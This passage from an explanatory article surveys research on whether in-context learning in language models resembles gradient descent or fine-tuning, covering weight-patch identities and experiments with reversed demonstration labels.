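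Another experiment put inputs and answers in separate tokens, which is closer to how text presents them. A two-layer network then matched only one gradient step. The first layer apparently copied each answer into the token holding its input, and the second performed the gradient step. Training succeeded only with softmax in the first layer, so softmax may help arrange the data even if it complicates the gradient step.

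*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) proves that a fixed number of layers in an ordinary transformer, with softmax and feed-forward layers, can take a gradient step on one demonstration or update a ridge regression solution to include one more demonstration. It then compares the predictions of standard algorithms with those of transformers of up to 16 layers, trained on sequences of 40 input–answer pairs.

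For inputs of eight numbers, the best-fitting algorithm depended on the network's depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was still poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty on large weights. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the answers, their large networks followed the Bayesian answer for these tasks, which is ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

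They also trained small networks, called probes, to recover quantities from a transformer's internal vectors. The probes could recover the summed products of inputs and answers starting around layer 7, and the least-squares weights starting around layer 12. Both gradient descent and ridge regression need those products early in the calculation, so the results support the idea that the transformer fits a small model internally but don't show which algorithm it uses.

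These results suggest that the Bayesian and gradient accounts may be compatible, with a single gradient step roughly approximating the Bayesian answer when a network is too shallow to compute it. If language models resemble the deeper networks, the last column of the table is a better guide than the other two. More demonstrations would then move the answer by smaller and smaller amounts until it fit them.

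However, both groups trained their networks only on regression problems laid out as demonstrations. Shen and colleagues point out that a claim about such networks is different from a claim about language models. Showing that some weights implement gradient descent, or that training on regression finds them, doesn't show that training on ordinary text leads to anything similar.

### Starting from a pretrained answer

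In the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, the hidden weights averaged zero across tasks, so zero was a sensible place to start. Pretraining presumably gives a language model a nonzero starting point, like the weight of +1 in the example. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the tasks' weights average something other than zero, linear attention can't in general reproduce a gradient step that starts from that average. Adding heads doesn't solve the problem, and for inputs of $d$ numbers, heads beyond $d+1$ bring no further improvement.

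The problem is that the question token includes an initial guess at the answer, and researchers usually set this guess to zero. What the layer adds to the guess depends entirely on the demonstrations, so with no demonstrations it would answer zero, whereas the model in the example should answer $x$. With the correct initial guess, a single head can perform the gradient step exactly.

The derivation above put the correct initial guess, $-W_0x_{\text{test}}$, in the question token. It therefore describes how demonstrations could modify a pretrained answer only if something else has already computed that answer. Earlier layers of a full transformer could compute it, and Xie, Yuan and colleagues discuss related work in which a feed-forward layer makes the initial guess learnable.

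They also tested two language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on rating how similar two sentences are. Including an explicit initial guess in the prompt consistently reduced the error. We would expect this from the theory, but it is weak evidence for gradient descent, since a reasonable guess could also help a model that used some other method.

### Demonstrations as an added weight matrix

Dai and colleagues make a bolder claim, about real language models and about fine-tuning those models themselves. They begin with the output of an ordinary attention head for a query $q$:

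$$F(q)=W_V[X';X]\;\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[X';X])^{\top}q}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

$X'$ contains the vectors of the demonstration tokens, and $X$ those of the question so far. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_K$ turn them into values and keys, and $\sqrt d$ is a scaling factor. Dai and colleagues then drop the softmax and the scaling factor, "for ease of qualitative analysis". What is left is a plain sum over tokens, which separates into two parts:

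$$\tilde F(q)=\underbrace{W_VX(W_KX)^{\top}}_{W_{\text{ZSL}}}\,q+\underbrace{W_VX'(W_KX')^{\top}}_{\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}}\,q=(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$$

$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ depends only on the question and gives the head's output when there are no demonstrations. The demonstrations add a second matrix, which is a sum with one term for each of their tokens:

$$\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}=\sum_i (W_Vx_i')(W_Kx_i')^{\top}$$

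A gradient update to a linear layer has the same form, with an error signal in place of $W_Vx_i'$ and an input in place of $W_Kx_i'$. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values $W_Vx_i'$ "meta-gradients" and conclude that attention applies a kind of training update.

Dai and colleagues' algebra is correct for linear attention, but it establishes much less than von Oswald and colleagues' construction. Gradient descent stops changing a model once its answers are right, because the error signal is then zero. Von Oswald and colleagues choose a value matrix that computes this error, whereas Dai and colleagues use whatever value matrix pretraining produced. Nothing in their derivation makes that matrix's output an error or makes the added matrix reduce any loss. Any text in the context would add a matrix of this form, even if it contained no examples of a task.

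The missing softmax also matters. With softmax, demonstrations take attention away from the question's own tokens, so the first term changes too, and the output no longer splits into a fixed matrix and an addition to it. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) partly addresses this for classification tasks by describing softmax attention as a gradient step in which demonstrations similar to the question count for more and the step size adapts to the context. But its evidence comes from synthetic tasks, and it doesn't show that a language model's step matches what fine-tuning the whole model would do.

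### Overlap with fine-tuning

The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore rests mostly on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets, most of them about sentiment or opinion. They gave each model up to 32 demonstrations in its context, then separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, in the same order as the prompt.

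Their first measure used the questions that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. Prompting with demonstrations also corrected 85.56% of these in the smaller model and 89.39% in the larger. A large overlap was likely anyway, because prompting was right on about 76% of all questions, averaged over the datasets. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, prompting the smaller model with demonstrations corrected 91.84% of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, and it was right on 92.7% of the whole set.

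The overlap also leaves out the many questions that prompting corrected and fine-tuning did not. On SST-2, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. Prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons across both models. Part of its lead may come from the choice of examples, because Dai and colleagues selected the set that worked best in the prompt and then used the same set for fine-tuning. Even so, two methods with such different accuracy are not equivalent under these conditions.

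The second measure compared how demonstrations and fine-tuning each change the output of the model's attention layers. The cosine similarity between the two changes is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger, compared with roughly 0 when Dai and colleagues substituted random vectors. They also found that, with demonstrations present, the model's pattern of attention to the question's tokens was more similar to its pattern after fine-tuning than before.

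Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues rescaled every output vector to length 1 before calculating the changes. Let $z$ be a layer's original output, and let $r$ and $r'$ be two random updates, unrelated to $z$ and to each other, with $\|r\|^2=\|r'\|^2=3\|z\|^2$. By Pythagoras' theorem, $z+r$ is twice as long as $z$, so after rescaling, the first change is

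$$\frac{z+r}{2\|z\|}-\frac{z}{\|z\|}=\frac{r-z}{2\|z\|}$$

The second change is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both now contain $-z$, which makes them look related:

$$\cos(r-z,\;r'-z)=\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\|z\|\cdot 2\|z\|}=\frac14$$

Two unrelated updates can therefore score 0.25, more than either average Dai and colleagues reported. Their random baseline scored about zero because it replaced only one of the two changes. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the test on the smaller model, the average was 0.187 with the rescaling and 0.102 without it.

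They also ran the comparison on untrained models, which could not learn in context. Without the rescaling, the untrained model's similarity was higher than the trained model's on three of five datasets, equal on one and lower on one. Any resemblance in an untrained model must come from the transformer's design or from the measure, which undermines this evidence for implicit fine-tuning. The trained model scored higher on a corrected measure of changes in attention, by a clear margin on three of the five datasets, so some of the resemblance may come from training.

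Deutch and colleagues then tested a weaker version of the hypothesis. When a model processes a prompt, the effect of the demonstrations on a layer can depend only on the layers below it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers above. Their alternative treats each layer's output as the model's final prediction and updates only that layer. This raised the average similarity of the output changes from 0.102 to 0.167, and of the attention changes from 0.267 to 0.336. Prompting may thus have more in common with layer-by-layer training than with ordinary fine-tuning, though the similarity is still low.

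### Order, sparsity and outputs in LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues tested the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent in a different way, using LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. Their simplest argument is that equivalent procedures would be equally sensitive to the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up or averages the examples' gradients, so their order doesn't affect the result, but rearranging the demonstrations in a prompt changes a language model's answers.

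This rules out the whole-batch version, but a single pass through the examples one at a time can also be sensitive to order, because each example changes the weights before the next one is processed. Dai and colleagues trained this way, and Akyürek and colleagues' construction also handles demonstrations one at a time. Shen and colleagues therefore also tried stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a variant with adaptive step sizes. Across ten orderings of eight news-classification examples, both were considerably less sensitive to order than prompting. This is evidence against the versions they tried, although order sensitivity in training also depends on the step size.

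Their argument about sparsity is weaker. If LLaMA-7B's key and query matrices looked like those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of their entries would be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues note that their construction is not unique, because only certain products of the matrices have to match. A network could also spread each input and answer across many vector entries, and the same calculation would then use dense matrices. The lack of zeros therefore shows only that LLaMA-7B doesn't contain the construction in its published form.

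Comparing outputs is more informative. Shen and colleagues gave the model one to eight demonstrations, or fine-tuned it on the same examples, and compared the ten most probable tokens from each version. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, where the theories suggest the small internal model might be. The lists from prompting and fine-tuning overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in a different order.

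Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on the news-classification set and 49% on SST-2. Fine-tuning on 512 examples gave 69% and 75%. Prompting with a few demonstrations did about as well as fine-tuning on hundreds of examples, which suggests that the demonstrations mainly helped the model recognise a task it had already learned.

However, Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning went through the examples 200 times, so the poor results with eight examples may partly reflect overfitting. The experiment fairly tests fine-tuning as people often practise it, but not the hypothesis that each layer takes a single step of gradient descent, for which it is a poor test. Shen and colleagues concede that they may have tested too strong a claim, namely that in-context learning and gradient descent are equivalent for every pretrained transformer and every well-defined task. They also could not search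 every part of LLaMA-7B for a small model that changes as the theories describe, so LLaMA-7B may still perform gradient descent on such a model.

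## Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

Dai and colleagues had to drop the softmax from attention to turn demonstrations into an added weight matrix. *Learning without training*, by Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google Research, keeps the softmax and gets an exact result by changing the feed-forward layer that follows attention. Context reaches that layer only through attention, so a suitable change to the layer's first weight matrix can produce the same output without the context.

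### The patch for one query

Let $x$ be the token the model is processing, such as the last token of a question, and $C$ the context before it. The attention output at that position is $A(C,x)$ with the context and $A(x)$ without it, and $\delta=A(C,x)-A(x)$ is the difference. If $W$ is the first feed-forward matrix, the weight patch is

$$\Delta_xW=\frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

Multiplying the patch by $A(x)$ leaves $W\delta$, so

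$$(W+\Delta_xW)\,A(x)=WA(x)+W\delta=WA(C,x)$$

The rest of the layer then gets the same input as it would with the context, and gives the same output. This works as long as $A(x)$ isn't zero. The same formula can remove just part of the context, for example the demonstrations but not the instruction before them.

The patch has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It acts only on the part of the input that lies along $A(x)$ and maps anything perpendicular to $A(x)$ to zero. Many other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. In a real transformer block, a skip connection also carries the attention output past the feed-forward layer, so the full theorem adds $\delta$ to a bias vector at the end of the block. In a stack of blocks, each block gets its own patches.

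Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, and the attention output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 2) with it. Then $\delta$ is (0, 2), and the patch is

$$\Delta_xW=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The patched matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), just as the context did. But the patch does nothing for a different query whose attention output without the context is (0, 1). If the context would also have added (0, 2) for that query, the query needs its own patch, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2).

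Fine-tuning makes one change to the weights that applies to every query, whereas the effect of a context varies with the query. Chlon and Huang explain this difference by writing what the context adds to a softmax attention head as a weight matrix with one coefficient per context token. The model in effect recomputes these coefficients for each query, and fine-tuning corresponds to freezing them. In linear attention the coefficients are the same for every query, which is why the earlier constructions could treat the demonstrations as one fixed addition to the weights.

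### Gradient descent by construction

Dherin and colleagues also describe how the patch changes as the context grows by one token at a time. They write each change as a step of gradient descent:

$$W_{i+1}=W_i-h\,\nabla_WL_i(W_i),\qquad L_i(W)=\operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top}W)$$

The learning rate $h$ is $1/\|A(x)\|^2$. The term $\Delta_i$ measures how much the next token changes the attention output, so a token that doesn't change the output produces no weight update.

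Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that this gradient-descent form follows algebraically from adding up the changes. Any sequence of changes can be written this way. Suppose a single weight moves from 0 to 3 and then to −5. With a learning rate of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss $-3W$ and the second is a gradient step on the loss $8W$. Each loss is constructed from the move itself, so the same method would work for any other moves. These losses also have no minimum for the weight to move toward, unlike the squared error in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which is lowest when the weights fit the demonstrations. Dherin and colleagues recover that squared error only for linear attention with specially chosen weights.

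The general result holds for any prompt, even one without examples, and for any weights, even those of an untrained network. So an untrained model reading random tokens would perform "gradient descent" in this sense, although it would learn nothing useful.

Dherin and colleagues tested whether the implicit changes resemble real learning, using a one-layer transformer trained on regression problems with two input numbers. They computed the patch for contexts of increasing length, then separately fine-tuned the same feed-forward matrix on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. The error on new questions fell in a similar way with both methods, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions.

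The algebra doesn't guarantee this agreement, so it is evidence that the patch tracked the task in that network. However, the network had been trained on this kind of problem, and two methods that solve a regression with two unknowns will give similar answers. In language models, Deutch and colleagues and Shen and colleagues found much weaker agreement.

Dherin and colleagues also replaced attention with a recurrent network. With attention, each further example changed the patch less, and the changes approached zero. With the recurrent network, the changes stayed erratic. The theorem covers both designs, so this difference could only be found by measuring the trained networks. Dherin and colleagues suggest that the difference explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. Recurrent networks aren't always worse, though, since Xie and colleagues found that LSTMs, which are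 recurrent, beat transformers on GINC.

### Exact patches in Gemma and Falcon

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to any token position and any block, and the patch still had rank one. But many current models, including Google's Gemma, lack the bias vector that the original theorem needs for the skip connection. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found another place for the difference. A Gemma block multiplies each entry of its feed-forward output by a trained scale $m$. Two matrices take the place of $W$, and each gets a rank-one patch. The scale then changes by

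$$\Delta m_j=\frac{\delta_j}{h_j}$$

where $h_j$ is the $j$-th entry of the feed-forward output before scaling. If $\delta_j$ is 2 and $h_j$ is 0.5, the scale rises by 4. Very small values of $h_j$ make the change enormous, so rounding errors matter.

The researchers tested the patches on Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. One prompt was a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The patched model received neither the prompt nor the words generated so far, and the researchers recomputed its patches for every new token. With 32-bit arithmetic, all its tokens matched those of the original model. With a less precise 16-bit format, 87.5% matched, and a version of the method that relies less on the division raised this to 100%. For Falcon-7B, a model with a simpler block, all tokens matched in both formats.

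These matches confirm the algebra and the code but reveal little about Gemma, because the method first runs the model with the full context, records the output of every block, and then solves for patches that reproduce those outputs. Goldwaser and colleagues call their framework a "descriptive lens" and say it doesn't show that the model actually learns this way. The theorem also doesn't determine where the change belongs, since infinitely many sets of patches give the same output. In principle, patching the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context, although this was numerically unreliable in practice.

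### Why an exact identity predicts nothing

Suppose that in the two-dimensional example, the second number measures how boastful the model's answer will be. The context raised it from 0 to 2, so the patch has a 2 in its lower left corner. If the context had made the model more modest, lowering the number to −2, the patch would have −2 there. If the context had made no difference, the patch would be zero. The formula is exact in all three cases, so we can't use it to predict which one will occur, or whether a hundred demonstrations would have more effect than ten.

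The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that context shifts behaviour towards what it demonstrates, or that enough context overrides training. Even a model that ignored every demonstration would satisfy the theorem. To get a prediction, we would need to add a rule for how $\delta$ depends on the context, for example that each demonstration moves $\delta$ by the same amount in the same direction. An experiment could refute that rule but not the theorem, which is an identity.

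The theorem gives a little more support to the claim that context is equivalent to fine-tuning. It answers the objection that a model with fixed weights can't do anything comparable to training, since for any one query some change of weights has exactly the same effect as the context. But to be equivalent to fine-tuning, the context would have to match the change of weights that fine-tuning on the same text would make, and that same change would have to work for every query. The theorem gives a different change for each query and doesn't cover fine-tuning.

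### One patch for many queries

Unlike the exact patches, a fixed patch can fail. Researchers compute it from one set of queries, usually by least squares, which finds the single matrix whose effects come closest to those of the context across that set. They can then check the patch on other queries.

Suppose the context in the example adds (0, 2) to every query. A matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 2) has the right effect on (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it adds (0, 4) to a third query, (1, 1), which is twice the correct amount. The least-squares fit to all three queries replaces each 2 in the matrix with 4/3, which adds about (0, 1.33) to the first two queries and (0, 2.67) to the third. Adding a fixed vector, (0, 2), would be exact here, but only because this context affects every query in the same way.

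Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, combined a fixed vector with fixed matrices in every layer of Gemma 3 1B. The vector is the average of the differences $\delta$, much like those used in activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state. Five or ten examples were enough to compute the patch for most tasks. These were the scores on several of them:

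| Task | With the prompt | With the patch instead |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Matching countries and capitals | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

The translation scores measure similarity in meaning to the right answer, so they may overstate how many words the model translated correctly. In another test, the model had to rewrite toxic sentences. About 91% of the originals were toxic, compared with 6.7% of the rewrites with the prompt and 6.2% with the patch. But the patched model's rewrites were somewhat less similar to the reference versions, scoring 62.2 instead of 68.1.

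Most of these prompts only select one of the model's existing abilities, which seems easy for a fixed patch to do. It is therefore surprising that the patch for capitals lost about 40% of the accuracy, since that prompt is just as simple. The dictionary is a harder test because its entries were new to the model. Its patches had partly fitted the wording of the questions used to compute them. When Mazzawi and colleagues reworded the questions, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% with 32 entries and from 100% to 83.3% with four.

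*PatchKV* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) found a similar gap with whole passages of text. A model normally stores the keys and values of all the tokens in its context so that later tokens can attend to them. The researchers discarded most or all of this store and fitted a patch to make up for the loss, using least squares with a penalty on large entries. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the patch alone recovered up to 73% of the model's accuracy with the full passage. With neither the store nor the patch, accuracy was close to zero.

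They also measured perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts a text perfectly and rises as its predictions get worse. With 2% of the store left, one version of the patch gave a perplexity of 1.00 on the text used to compute it. On the correct answers to new questions, perplexity was 32.8, compared with 180.6 without the patch and 8.8 with the full store. The patch therefore carried over a good deal of information about the passage, but much less than that 1.00 would suggest.

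Skianis and Likas (2026) report the least favourable result, in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, 16 examples of each of six tasks, such as finding antonyms or doubling a number. The model scored 89.3% on average with the examples in its context, 12.8% with a patch made by averaging Dherin and colleagues' formula over 16 queries instead, and 0.3% with neither. With the patch, it scored 58.8% on capitals but zero on French translation and arithmetic.

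Skianis and Likas warn that a different implementation might do better. Theirs changed only one layer, and it averaged the patches instead of fitting one patch to all the queries. In the two-dimensional example, averaging the patches for (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give each query only half the change it needs.

They also trained a rank-one change to a single feed-forward matrix on the same 16 examples, using gradient descent. It scored 88.2%, almost as much as putting the examples in context. A small, fixed change can therefore encode these tasks, even though averaging the exact patches didn't produce one. But the trained change did much worse on five new wordings of the prompt, averaging 17.1%. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 24.7%, and examples in context gave 79.9%. Part of this gap comes from the design of the test, because the examples in context used the new wording and the training examples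 did not.

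## Demonstrations with reversed labels

A weight patch can reproduce the effect of any context, so only an experiment can show whether context overrides training when the two conflict. The cleanest test is to reverse the labels in the demonstrations. If every positive review is labelled negative and every negative one positive, the model's answer can match its training or the demonstrations, but not both.

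Accuracy in these experiments usually means agreement with the true labels, so a score below 50% shows that the context has overridden what the model learned in training. A model that reverses every answer scores close to 0%.

### Why random labels are a different test

The random-answer experiments in the Stanford AI Lab post come from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). They tested six language models on 26 datasets, using each model in two ways and counting the results as 12 models. With 16 demonstrations, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Other changes lowered scores more. When the models predicted labels directly, scores were 5 to 16 points lower with random English words as labels than with random labels from the permitted set.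 Most of the benefit of demonstrations therefore seemed to come from showing the models which answers were allowed and what kind of text they would be given.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition, in which the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it already knows from training, from task learning, in which it picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels. With random labels, the model can still recognize the task but has no consistent pairing to learn. Random labels also don't consistently contradict training, because about half of them are right in a two-label task.

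Suppose the correct label is nine times as probable as the wrong one under normal use of the labels, and the wrong label is nine times as probable as the correct one under reversed use. Each correct label in the demonstrations then multiplies the odds of normal use against reversed use by nine, and each wrong label divides them by nine. Eight correct and eight wrong labels therefore leave the prior odds unchanged. If all the labels are reversed, four are enough to make reversed use more probable, even if normal use starts out 1,000 times as probable.

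The model could also allow for the possibility that the labels were assigned by coin toss. After eight correct and eight wrong labels, the odds of this explanation against each of the other two have risen by a factor of about 3,500. A model that allowed for it would become much less confident but still favour the true label, so its accuracy would hardly change.

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) observed this pattern in LLaMA and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave the correct answer, even when accuracy barely changed. The effect was stronger with more demonstrations and in larger models. Min and colleagues were likely to miss it because they measured accuracy or similar scores, used 16 demonstrations,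 and tested mostly models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong, which in a two-label task is the same as reversing them. In three of four comparisons, the models kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct demonstrations. In the fourth, GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points. So in 2022, models of this size seemed to mostly ignore reversed labels.

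### Larger models and instruction tuning

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels, from none to all, with 16 demonstrations per label. They averaged the results over six tasks. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with every label reversed. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing.

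Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override training emerges with model size. A larger model presumably has firmer expectations about what "positive" means, but it is also better at telling which reviews are positive, so each reversed label gives it more evidence of the reversal. In the example above, the correct label was nine times as probable as the wrong one. If a weaker model makes it only 1.5 times as probable, overcoming the same prior takes 18 demonstrations instead of four. Small models may therefore resist a reversal because they learn little from each example, rather than because they have firmer expectations.

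Another experiment by Wei and colleagues supports this. They replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so the models had no existing meaning to override. This reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones, and on a test of whether one sentence implies another, only the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing.

Instruction-tuned versions of PaLM, which were fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions, learned the labels "foo" and "bar" better than the originals, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. But none of them scored below chance when every label was reversed. This result seems to depend on the tuning, because text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family, still reversed most of its answers. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning with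 arbitrary symbols as labels, which restored the ability to follow reversed labels even though the fine-tuning data contained none.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment on models with and without instruction tuning, using 16 demonstrations and 1,000 test prompts per dataset. It again found that reversed labels swayed larger models more easily.

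### Whether the old preference ever disappears

Kossen and colleagues recorded a model's predictions after every demonstration until the context was full. In their examples, most answers eventually followed the reversed labels, so the context overrode what the models had learned in training. But the models' confidence levelled off below what they reached with normal labels. On film reviews, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.52 higher with reversed labels for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 0.17 higher for the 70-billion-parameter version. On news topics, the gap was larger for the bigger model. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first but made no difference after many demonstrations.

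Kossen and colleagues conclude that preferences from pretraining have a permanent effect. Their test is stricter than whether context overrides those preferences, because the model must become as confident in the reversed labels as in the normal ones. A Bayesian predictor that assigned some probability to the reversal would eventually become equally confident, so the plateau is evidence against the simplest Bayesian account. However, the contexts held only a few thousand tokens, so calling the effect permanent is an extrapolation.

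*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) studied prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. It extended the test to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts far longer contexts. With few demonstrations, the model matched reversed sentiment labels less accurately than normal ones, but it caught up as demonstrations were added. At least on simple tasks, the plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw was therefore probably due to the limits of their models or context length.

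### An override rate that can only be zero

By this point the open question was about small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight of them, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight tasks with up to eight demonstrations. He concluded that such models cannot reverse their labels, mainly because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every condition. The rate is

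$$P\big(f(x)=y^*(x)\ \text{and}\ f(x)=\phi(y^*(x))\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $y^*(x)$ the true label, and $\phi$ the rule that replaces each label with a different one. An answer would have to be "positive" and "negative" at once to count. The rate is zero for a model that reverses every answer perfectly, for one that ignores the demonstrations and for one that guesses, so it contains no information about any of them.

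The paper's introduction describes the rate as counting answers that are correct under the reversed labels. That would have been a useful measure, and Krishna Kumar reports it under another name, prompt alignment. It can also be worked out from the accuracies, since with two labels every answer that disagrees with the true label agrees with the reversed one. These are the accuracies on film reviews:

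| Model | No demonstrations | 1 reversed | 2 reversed | 4 reversed | 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.9% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
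| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

After eight reversed demonstrations, the base version of Llama followed the reversal in 62.6% of its answers. The demonstrations had overridden its training, and its accuracy on the original labels was still falling steeply. Most of the other models were also shifting toward the reversed labels and might have followed them more than half the time with a few more examples, although Gemma 3 4B hardly changed. The view that only very large models can reverse labels is therefore out of date, at least for simple sentiment tasks.

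The first reversed demonstration raised Gemma 3 1B's accuracy from 48.9% to 84.0%. Its label was wrong, but it showed the model what an answer should look like, as Min and colleagues' results would suggest.

The tasks with more than two labels support Krishna Kumar's claim better. He rotated the four news-topic labels, so that "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business", and so on. The instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of its answers followed the rotation, which is less than guessing would give. The demonstrations disrupted the old use of the labels without establishing the new one. However, the eight demonstrations covered each label only about twice, which may have been too few to establish the new use.

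### Reversal without attention

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared three transformers with two state-space models and two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A state-space model replaces attention with a fixed-size summary that it updates at every token, and the hybrids combine both designs. The study used 16 datasets and up to 32 demonstrations in which each label was consistently replaced by another, and scored the answers against the changed labels.

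All seven models scored higher with these demonstrations than with none, and the models with attention gained most from additional examples. The gradient-descent constructions rely on attention, but the state-space models learned without it, as did the LSTMs trained on GINC.

The result shows that demonstrations shift a model's answers toward the changed labels, but not that they override its training. Without demonstrations, a model that knows the task gives the true labels and scores badly against the changed ones, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A rise from 10% to 40% would count as a gain even though most answers still followed training.

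### Copying labels or learning a mapping

The models may simply be repeating labels they have just seen, without learning that "negative" now means "positive". *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strong this tendency can be in six models, with up to eight billion parameters, that had to name the animal in short descriptions of dogs and cats. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. A single correct "dog" example just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

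This is a more complete collapse than any reversed-label experiment has produced, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can learn a new mapping, because the demonstrations are consistent with the rule "always answer cat", which a model can follow without using the description.

Liu also used five nonsense words as labels, mixed at random. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". He argues that this contradicts Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, because no coherent source would produce such labels, so the model should fall back on sensible answers. But a source that fills the answer slot with words from a short list seems possible, and it fits the prompt better than a source that names animals. Also, in Liu's version of the task with four animals, the correct word had a probability of at most 0.2% before the models saw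 any demonstrations. The nonsense labels may therefore have failed to raise the probability of "dog" rather than lowered it.

Liu also argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and then discard it. In Llama 3.2 1B, he could read the correct answer from the middle layers, but the later layers replaced it with the demonstrated label. However, Bayes' rule constrains the final probabilities, not the order of the steps used to compute them. A network could compute the answer using the labels' normal meanings, then give it little weight.

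The simplest control for separating repetition from learning is the reversed-label test itself, if both labels appear equally often in the demonstrations and the test. A model that repeated labels without regard to the input would score 50%, so a model that scores 37.4% or 22.5% must be using the content of the new review.

Arbitrary labels keep models from relying on what the labels mean, provided the labels are neutral. Pan and colleagues found that even "0" has a negative connotation. Kossen and colleagues dealt with this by testing A for negative and B for positive, then the reverse, and found the two about equally easy to learn. They also had models identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. Nearly all did better than guessing, although pretraining could not have taught them which label went with which author's style.

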